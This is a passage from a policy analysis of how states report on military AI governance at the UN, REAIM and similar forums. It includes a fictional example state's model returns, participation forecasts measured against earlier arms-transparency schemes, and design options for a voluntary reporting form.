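| Japan | Basic policy, 2024 | No procedure described | Seven priority fields, no systems |
| Norway | Strategy, 2023 | Testing throughout a system's life, as a principle | Possible uses only |
| Russia | Armed forces concept paper, 2022 | Recommends tests at every stage | None named |
| Singapore | Principles, 2021 | Testing to a level that suits the intended use | None named |
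| South Korea | None named, but has three new defence bodies | Supports rigorous testing protocols | Pilot project at a peacekeeping camp in South Sudan |
| Spain | Strategy, 2023 | Audits, and tests outside the setting in which a system was trained | Areas of use only |
| Ukraine | None named | No procedure described | Says it uses military AI, names no system |

None of the systems that states named chooses targets or fires weapons. France's acoustic software helps operators find important signals in large amounts of sound data, and its offline translation system lets troops talk to local people. Three of the states in the table, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, were at war when they replied, and none of them named a system. This resembles selective reporting in the Register. The resolution focused on areas other than autonomous weapons, which explains some of these omissions, but it did not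 exclude software that recommends targets to a human commander.

In their replies, states wrote mostly about how they should review and test military AI. Austria pointed out that a protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. France added that these reviews need new methods for AI, and that states should repeat them when an update could significantly change a weapon's effects. Spain, which went furthest on testing, wanted developers to try a system under heavy load and in changing scenarios, and said that risk assessment and auditing already take place in each phase of a system's life. But no state described a review it had completed, gave a test result or said how often a system had failed.

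Russia opposes new rules, but its reply listed specific ways to keep control of an AI-based weapon, such as limiting its targets, its operating time and the area it covers, and testing it in realistic conditions. Russia also wrote that a human operator "or an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. The reply does not make clear whether that system includes a person. Other governments would presumably like to know, but the UN's request for views gave nobody the task of following up.

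### The 2025 resolution and the Geneva exchanges

The General Assembly addressed military AI again on 1 December 2025, adopting resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. According to Bruun and colleagues, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Israel had voted for the 2024 resolution. The United States also opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons that day, after supporting the 2024 version. Bruun and colleagues attribute this switch partly to the change of administration.

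Resolution 80/58 provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report. International organisations, companies, academics and campaign groups could also take part. The Assembly set up the exchanges for states to share perspectives, not to collect national returns.

Many more governments supported the resolution than had sent in their views. Bruun and colleagues list 50 main co-sponsors, only 17 of which were among the 31 states that had replied by the cut-off. Another 17 were EU members, which may have been content with the EU's submission. The remaining 16, including Australia, Brazil, Canada and Türkiye, had not replied by then. Some of the Register's co-sponsors have also failed to report to it.

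### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Outside the UN, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it commit to measures such as rigorous testing, safeguards against unintended behaviour and efforts to reduce bias. Lithuania, which has endorsed it, describes it as a set of principles and best practices that are not legally binding.

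The United Nations report identifies only some of the states that have joined. The EU stated that all its members had signed, and Israel, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore and Ukraine reported their own endorsements. Austria and Germany chair a working group on oversight, where states share their experience of writing policies. The group is probably the closest thing to a regular exchange on military AI governance, but only endorsing states take part.

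The Netherlands and South Korea started the other main process, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, 58 states agreed on a call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, which calls on states to develop legal review procedures and confidence-building measures and encourages them to exchange information. Every EU member endorsed the Blueprint, as did Britain, Chile, Peru, Singapore and Ukraine. Spain was due to host the third summit in September 2025, but it was postponed to February 2026.

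Russia rejected the summits as divisive and argued that their documents ignored the views of some of the states concerned and could not serve as a basis for further work. China and India did not mention the summits or the Declaration in their replies, and China instead promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Egypt and Pakistan saw some value in efforts outside the UN but warned that these initiatives could fragment the rules.

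Nothing in the endorsing states' accounts suggests that either process requires a report. A government can therefore sign both documents without disclosing which tests it has introduced or whether it had the same tests before signing, so the number of endorsements is a poor measure of how much states disclose.

### Proposals for voluntary disclosure

The proposal most like the Register came from Pakistan, which had asked the Conference on Disarmament in 2023 to add military AI to its agenda. In its 2025 reply, Pakistan suggested that the Secretary-General publish regular assessments and keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and their risks, based on information that states volunteer. States might later negotiate a UN register of military applications of AI, though Pakistan preferred to use existing forums for now. States may find it easier to disclose the rules that apply to military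 AI, which a governance report would cover, than the capabilities in Pakistan's proposed catalogue.

Other governments proposed sharing policies. Norway encouraged states to publish their military AI strategies. Indonesia wanted them to share strategies and lessons learned, and also capabilities "where appropriate", which would let each state decide which capabilities to disclose. Chile and South Korea favoured exchanging good practices, and Britain mentioned new communication channels and transparency mechanisms to reduce the risk of misinterpretation.

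Russia also supported a form of disclosure. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed on guidelines for autonomous weapons. Russia wrote that exchanging information on how each state applies them would build confidence and increase transparency. A report based on those guidelines would leave out much of military AI, such as logistics and intelligence software. But Russia has already accepted the guidelines, unlike the REAIM documents.

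The Secretary-General recommended that states develop transparency measures regionally. In February 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations went some way toward this by promising to exchange information and best practices on AI in defence. Their promise is vaguer than a commitment to file an annual return, and the region's reporting to the Register had collapsed a decade earlier.

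UNIDIR has done much of the preparatory work. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* (2025) sets out a ten-step road map for governing military AI nationally and internationally. UNIDIR also published draft guidelines in 2024 for writing a national strategy on AI in security and defence. If many governments followed the guidelines, readers could compare their strategies more easily, even without a UN form.

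### The Advisory Board's list

The most recent list of options comes from the Advisory Board. The United Nations reports that, for emerging technologies in general, the board suggested voluntary transparency declarations, procedures for notifying other states of incidents, communication channels to prevent escalation, and common terminology. For military AI, it added information-sharing, common standards for testing and evaluation, structured dialogues, and help for states with less technical capacity. The board expected such measures to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term.

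A transparency declaration could be made on a regular schedule, like a return to the Register. Incident notification would require a government to admit a failure quickly after it happened, perhaps to the state that the failure had alarmed. Common testing standards need not involve disclosure, but without them other governments would learn very little from a statement that a system "passed its tests".

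The Board also named three practical difficulties. The first was whether the measures should address safety risks, security risks or both. Switzerland's reply to the Secretary-General shows how hard these are to separate with an example: an AI system trained on flawed data mistakes routine troop movements for hostile ones and prompts a pre-emptive attack. The flawed data are a safety problem, and the attack is a security problem for the neighbouring state. A form that covered only accidents or only military doctrine would miss part of such a case.

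It is also unclear which actors the measures should cover. Private companies drive much AI innovation, and Norway warned that armed forces relying on commercial systems may lose control over updates. A defence ministry might not know how a supplier trained its model, and so be unable to report it. The Board wanted better ways to build trust between states and companies and encourage companies to take part. The Secretary-General's 2025 report includes the views of only one company, Microsoft.

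Finally, states would have to agree on which outcomes the measures should prevent. They would need to ask about target selection and legal review to prevent harm to civilians, about early warning and nuclear command to prevent accidental war, and about exports and security to prevent proliferation. Egypt wanted discussions to focus on target selection and command and control, not logistics or surveillance. Argentina wanted a clear line between lethal and non-lethal uses.

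Governments disagree on the basic terms. Israel noted that they interpret "artificial intelligence" in different ways, and Russia noted that international law has no agreed definition of an AI-based weapon. The Register's founders, by contrast, could define a tank by its weight and the calibre of its gun. Norway and Peru insist on "meaningful human control", whereas Russia considers the phrase legally empty and politicised. A form that asked governments how they ensure such control would therefore favour one side of the dispute.

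### Secrecy, capacity and legitimacy

None of the 31 states rejected voluntary exchanges of information outright, but several set limits. Egypt warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms", and Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. States also have practical reasons for secrecy. Britain warned that enemies may try to poison the data behind an AI system or tamper with its components. A government that named its data sources, or listed the conditions in which it had tested a system, might show an attacker what to target.

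This objection is strong against detailed technical reports but weaker against reports on governance. A government can disclose who must approve a system, which tests are compulsory and when a legal review must be repeated, without revealing how well any system performs. Britain has already published an ethics policy, and Japan has published its defence ministry's priorities for AI. France named several systems without giving their accuracy or weaknesses. But other governments would learn less from such a report than from test results, and they could not easily check whether commanders follow the published rules in wartime.

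Unequal capacity is a separate problem. The Advisory Board feared a "two-tiered architecture" in which states with less technical capacity could not carry out some measures. Indonesia noted that developing countries have limited means to build or govern these technologies, and El Salvador made a similar point about Latin America and the Caribbean. The usual answer is training, which the Board called an integral part of any effective framework. A simple form would also help, since a state with no military AI could just say so. El Salvador and Peru both replied to the Secretary-General, so a small state can take part when the request is open-ended. They would find it harder to complete a form that covered testing protocols.

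Some governments fear that transparency would make AI weapons seem acceptable. Mexico wrote that the word "responsible" should not imply that Mexico accepts the development or use of autonomous military AI. Iran wanted to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application", and preferred binding agreements to political ones. Russia also dislikes the word "responsible", but because it sees the criteria behind the word as a Western attempt to set new rules for weapons that existing law already covers.

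El Salvador, which also wants a treaty eventually, offered a reasonable answer to the concern about binding law. It argued that the technology is moving faster than the law and that work on responsible behaviour could lay the foundation for later legal commitments. The Advisory Board likewise regarded voluntary measures as complements to existing frameworks, not replacements. These arguments will not persuade a government that expects voluntary measures to reduce the pressure to negotiate a treaty.

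The form's wording is easier to fix. The UN could ask each state which rules it applies to its military AI without calling the rules or the weapons "responsible", and could add a note that publishing a state's report does not imply approval of its contents. But a similar UN note about Taiwan in the Register did not satisfy China.

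## What the record predicts for voluntary reports on military AI governance

Governments have discussed transparency about military AI mostly in general terms, and it is hard to forecast how they would respond to something so vague. Suppose instead that the UN sent every member state this form each year:

1. Policy: which document sets the rules for military AI, and when did the government last change it?
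2. Legal review: who checks that an AI-enabled weapon is lawful, and which later changes to the weapon require a new check?
3. Testing: which tests must a system pass before the armed forces use it, and who can waive them?
4. Oversight: which body outside the chain of command checks that the armed forces follow these rules?
5. Serious incidents: how often did an AI-enabled system contribute to an unintended death, attack or border crossing, and what changed afterwards?

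Some governments have already accepted much of this in principle. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the text of the February 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, invites states to write testing requirements into their policies, carry out legal reviews and name a national focal point. It also invites them to share information on policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". The fifth question goes further than this text, which treats incident reporting as a national measure and does not propose that governments report incidents to one another.

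### Two returns from an invented state

Veldonia, a fictional medium-sized country, buys most of its military AI from foreign companies. It could truthfully file either of the following two returns for the same year.

| Question | Fuller return | Minimal return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Defence Directive 14 (public), adopted in March 2027 and unchanged since | Veldonia uses military AI responsibly and in line with international law |
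| Legal review | The ministry's lawyers review each weapon before purchase, and again after any update that affects how it selects targets. They completed seven reviews and rejected one weapon | Veldonia reviews new weapons as its legal obligations require |
| Testing | The army repeats the supplier's tests with jammed sensors and false data. Only the deputy minister can waive a test, and did so once | Systems undergo testing appropriate to their intended use |
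| Oversight | An inspector general reports to parliament every June. The latest report is public | The competent authorities exercise oversight at every level |
| Serious incidents | One. After a navigation update, a patrol drone spent 11 minutes over a neighbour's territory. The air force grounded the type and now tests every update | Veldonia has no incidents to report under its national criteria |

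The minimal return can reasonably be called boilerplate because almost any other government could truthfully have sent the same text. It would still count as one return in the participation figures, the same as the fuller one.

A rival reading the fuller return could infer from the waiver that Veldonia was in a hurry to field a system, and would learn from the incident that a faulty update can send its drones off course. These are the unintended inferences that Coe and Vaynman describe. A cautious official would probably cut the sentences about the waiver and the incident first, although a neighbour would most want to read them.

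### Comparison with the Register

| Feature | Register | Military AI governance report |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Numbers of weapons in seven defined categories | Rules and institutions, described in words |
| Second account | The other party to the transfer can file its own return | None, unless an incident affects another state |
| Outside evidence | Researchers, journalists and manufacturers often record deliveries | Directives and audits may be public, but daily practice rarely is |
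| Change from year to year | New transfers | Often none |
| Value to a rival | Shows part of an arsenal | Low for procedures, higher for test conditions and incidents |
| Nil return | No transfers in the seven categories | Depends on how the UN defines military AI |

Comparing exporters' and importers' returns to the Register already turns up far more mismatches than matches. No such comparison is possible for an internal review procedure, because no second state reports on it. A reader might confirm that a directive exists, but not that an officer followed it during an operation. Cross-border incidents are the exception, because a neighbouring state that saw a drone enter its territory can ask why the other state's report omits it.

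The form's main advantage is that describing a procedure usually reveals less than listing weapons. The subject of a return seems to affect who reports, since Middle Eastern governments have been much more willing to file Biological Weapons Convention returns than Register returns. China, Russia and India likewise sent the UN their views on military AI in a year when none of them appeared on the UN's list of military spending returns.

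But a return that reveals little to a rival may also do little to reassure that rival. The unraveling result, in which governments grow suspicious of states that don't report, depends on returns that prove something. If Veldonia could look as responsible with five empty sentences as with five informative ones, other governments would have little reason to read its return or to think worse of a state that sent none.

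### Forecasts

These forecasts are inferences from the record. They assume that the General Assembly creates the form in 2027 as a stand-alone instrument, that UNODA publishes every return but gets no extra staff, and that the first returns are due in 2028. Each range should contain the outcome about four times in five. The counts include late returns received up to twelve months after each deadline.

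An estimate for the early years can start from the 64 governments that have already shown an interest. Of these, 31 had sent the UN their views on military AI by its 2025 cut-off, and the other 33 co-sponsored that year's resolution without having replied. States that filed with the Register at least once in 2017–20 did so in 76 per cent of those years on average. At that rate, about 49 of the 64 would report in a given year. A few nil returns from small states would bring the total to roughly 55, or 28 per cent of UN members.

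A reasonable estimate is 35 to 75 returns on military AI a year. The low end matches the number of countries that signed the A Coruña summit's text, 35 of the 85 attending, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The high end is close to the 73 states that answered the UN's 2024 request for views on autonomous weapons.

Participation need not fall early on. The Register's collapse came in its second decade, and its tenth year was among its best. BWC reporting rose from 17 returns in its first year to 52 in its tenth. The older schemes also suggest how many governments are willing to fill in a yearly form on a military subject. The latest reasonably complete totals are 66 for the expenditure report (about 34 per cent of the UN's membership), 76 for the Register (39 per cent), 78 for the Arms Trade Treaty (40 per cent) and 113 for the BWC (59 per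 cent). The first three attract similar numbers of governments despite having quite different legal duties.

The best guess for the tenth year is 70 returns, or 36 per cent of UN members, within a range of 39 to 106. The number depends heavily on how the UN defines military AI, because the definition affects how many states can file nil returns, which made up more than two-fifths of the Register's total in 2000–03. Many small states could file nil returns if the UN counted only AI used in weapons and targeting, but hardly any could if it also counted office software.

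The next table estimates the chance that particular powers would file at least one return in the first three years.

| State | Chance | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea | About 90% each | All replied to the UN in 2025, and several already publish policies |
| China | 60% | Supports a new UN process, but did not sign REAIM's 2026 text |
| India | 50% | Replied in 2025 and has used the Register, but was not on the 2025 expenditure list |
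| Russia | 40% | Favours some exchange of information, but opposed the 2025 resolution |
| United States | 10% before January 2029 | Opposes a UN role and has left the Register |

The American position is the clearest. In 2025 the United States argued that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). In June 2026 UN members met in Geneva for what Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) called the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. The United States did not attend, according to *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis on the law and policy website Just Security. Russia attended, submitted a working paper and said it did not object to a multilateral dialogue if decisions required consensus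 and all the big powers took part. A president who ordered the country out of the Register is unlikely to submit a return, but the current term ends in January 2029, after only one round of returns.

The replies that states sent the UN in 2025 consisted largely of general principles. The UN had asked only for views, so a form with direct questions should draw more specific answers, but 60 to 85 per cent of returns would still probably give boilerplate answers to at least three of the five questions. After the first year, most governments would probably send the same text again, since very few have ever updated their initial reports under the Arms Trade Treaty. Few governments, perhaps three a year at most, would volunteer an incident that journalists had not already found.

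If a major power left, most other states would probably keep reporting, as they did after China left the Register and seem to have done since the United States left. For an AI form, the number of reports should fall by no more than 15 per cent within two years. Their content might suffer more, because rivals would have less reason to answer fully. But the United States is more likely to stay out from the start than to join and then leave.

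| Forecast | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Early participation | An average below 35 or above 75 returns a year for the first three years |
| Participation after a decade | Fewer than 39 or more than 106 returns in 2037 |
| Which powers take part | An American return before January 2029, or no return by the end of 2030 from two of the five likeliest states |
| Boilerplate | Fewer than 60 per cent of returns with boilerplate answers to three or more questions |
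| Repetition | More than a third of repeat reporters making a substantive change in the second year |
| Incidents | More than three returns in one year disclosing an incident that was not already public |
| Departure of a major power | A fall of more than 15 per cent in other states' returns within two years |

### How far the objections move the forecasts

Four schemes are a small reference class. If the AI form were a fifth draw from the same population, each of the five would be equally likely to have the highest participation, and equally likely to have the lowest. The chance that the new form would fall outside the range of the other four is therefore:

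2 / (4 + 1) = 40 per cent

The schemes aren't independent either, since many governments reuse their Arms Trade Treaty report for the Register. If the four schemes amount to only two separate cases, the chance rises to two in three. This objection widens the ranges but does not move their centre, so the tenth-year range runs from 20 to 55 per cent even though three of the four schemes lie between 34 and 40. The same rule gives the form a one-in-five chance of beating the BWC's 59 per cent. That seems too high for a form without a treaty or training unit to support it.

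The growth in BWC participation is the best reason to think that the forecast is too low. The rate rose from 23 per cent in 2003 to about 60 per cent in 2024, or roughly 1.8 percentage points a year. If the AI form had regular meetings and a funded support unit from the beginning, and these produced half of that yearly gain, they would add about nine points over a decade and raise the best guess from 36 to 45 per cent, or 87 returns. Without them, the best guess should stay at 36 per cent. The figure of half is itself a guess, because nobody has separated the effect of the support unit from the other causes of the BWC's growth.

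Governments may also care more about AI than they ever did about arms registers. In October 2026, 171 states supported a new UN resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, up from 166 a year earlier. All five major nuclear powers, including the United States, have helped fund a new centre on AI, peace and security at UNIDIR, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

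So far this interest has not made governments much more willing to commit to specifics. Around 60 countries endorsed the modest blueprint from the earlier REAIM summits, compared with 35 for the 2026 text. Dawn quotes Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, as saying that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Changes in American policy may also explain part of the drop. Just Security also warns of "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. Interest in AI might therefore add five to ten returns in the first few years, well within the early range, but there is little reason to expect it to last a decade.

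More interest could also make governments more secretive. If armed forces see AI as the main source of their advantage, officials may treat even testing rules as sensitive. This would affect the content of returns more than their number, because governments could still file minimal returns. This possibility moves the boilerplate forecast towards the top of its range.

### Whether reports could replace inspection

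For now, a report on military AI governance would not displace an inspection system, because none exists. Inspectors check whether a state has kept within a limit, and governments have not agreed on limits for most military uses of AI. This may change for some weapons. In November 2026, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers left open whether the result will be binding, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

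If states did agree on a limit, their returns could not verify that they were complying with it. Under a rule that a person must approve every attack, for example, a government could truthfully report that its directive requires approval, while in combat a tired operator approved one target after another without looking closely. Only system logs, interviews or observation of the unit would reveal this. Inspection would be hard too, because a government can change software the day after the inspectors leave, and the logs that prove compliance might also show an enemy how to defeat the system. Governments may prefer reports for this reason, even though reports are not better evidence.

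States submit reports under the BWC but are not inspected, and Shearer and colleagues' assessment of those reports gives little reason to think that reporting can make up for the lack of inspection. According to the United Nations, its Advisory Board has also concluded that transparency alone is "no longer a sufficient mechanism of accountability". Thompson Chengeta, a law professor on the Board, warned that minor technical gestures could not restore trust that states had lost over fundamental legal matters. A report on testing procedures would do little to restore trust in a state whose neighbours believed it was already using AI to break the laws of war.

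Reports could still be a useful supplement to inspections, since they commit a government to a description in advance. If Veldonia has reported that only the deputy minister can waive a test, an inspector can ask to see the waivers. Visits could serve as a step between reports and inspections. REAIM suggests that states explore visits to relevant facilities, and a neighbour would learn more from a day at Veldonia's test centre than from several years of reports. However, a government might cite its report as a reason to refuse anything more intrusive. A note on the form stating that a report is not evidence of compliance would make this harder.

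### Design choices

Funded support has the best evidence of the possible design choices, mainly the rise in first-time BWC filers as the support unit expanded its training. The one-to-one help that some officials prefer costs more per person than a large workshop. Voluntary contributions can stop at any time, but regular UN money can also be cut, as it was when the United Nations reduced its regular contribution to UNIDIR by 20 per cent for 2026. A small unit with money from both sources would be less exposed to a cut in either.

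There is a reasonably good case for linking the form to an existing process, though the effect of the link is hard to separate from that of the staff and meetings that come with it. REAIM, whose fourth summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, is a poor host for a universal form because its organisers did not invite Russia, and neither the United States nor China signed its latest text. The planned instrument on autonomous weapons would leave out most other military AI. Russia has suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which every UN member can attend, but the Commission works by consensus, so a single government could block the form. According to Just Security, American objections to an agenda item on emerging technologies kept the Commission from meeting formally in 2026.

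The General Assembly's process is probably the best place for voluntary reports on military AI. The October 2026 resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, as Nguyen reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Most states at the June meeting wanted a new UN process open to all. A tick-box like the Arms Trade Treaty's would be easy to add. If the instrument on autonomous weapons ends up requiring reports on legal reviews, a government could tick the box to let the UN copy its answer into the AI form.

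Asking for checkable documents would improve the quality of reports more than any other change. The form could ask for the title, date and web address of each policy, with an option to mark a document as classified. Readers could then distinguish a state with a secret directive from one that mentions none. But no scheme has tested this for AI, and states may submit fewer returns if the questions are more demanding. A sensible compromise would be to accept returns without documents but publish the number of states that supplied them, so that readers don't mistake high participation for informative reporting. The UN should also avoid offering ready-made sentences, which probably explain the false nil returns from Kuwait and Liberia.

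A forum that discusses the returns might not persuade more states to file, since similar discussions did little to increase filing under the BWC. A better argument for a forum is that someone would read the returns. Most of the BWC officials polled in 2024 said they rarely or never read the ones filed under that treaty. Discussing each of 55 returns for fifteen minutes would take almost 14 hours, more than two full days of UN meetings. Discussing a third of them each year would take less than one day, and every government would know in advance when its turn was coming.

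Letting states report privately probably brings in more governments, but the two treaties that allow it produce fewer public returns than the UN instruments do. As a compromise, the form could make answers public by default, let states withhold particular ones, and show readers which were withheld. States would probably withhold answers about incidents most often.

Incidents may not belong on a yearly form, because a neighbour alarmed by a stray drone needs an explanation within hours and a yearly report might arrive a year later. According to ABC News, an alert system between the United States and China was proposed in September 2026 for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. A direct channel of that kind would suit urgent incidents better. States could then use the yearly form to report only whether they have such a channel and how many times they used it.
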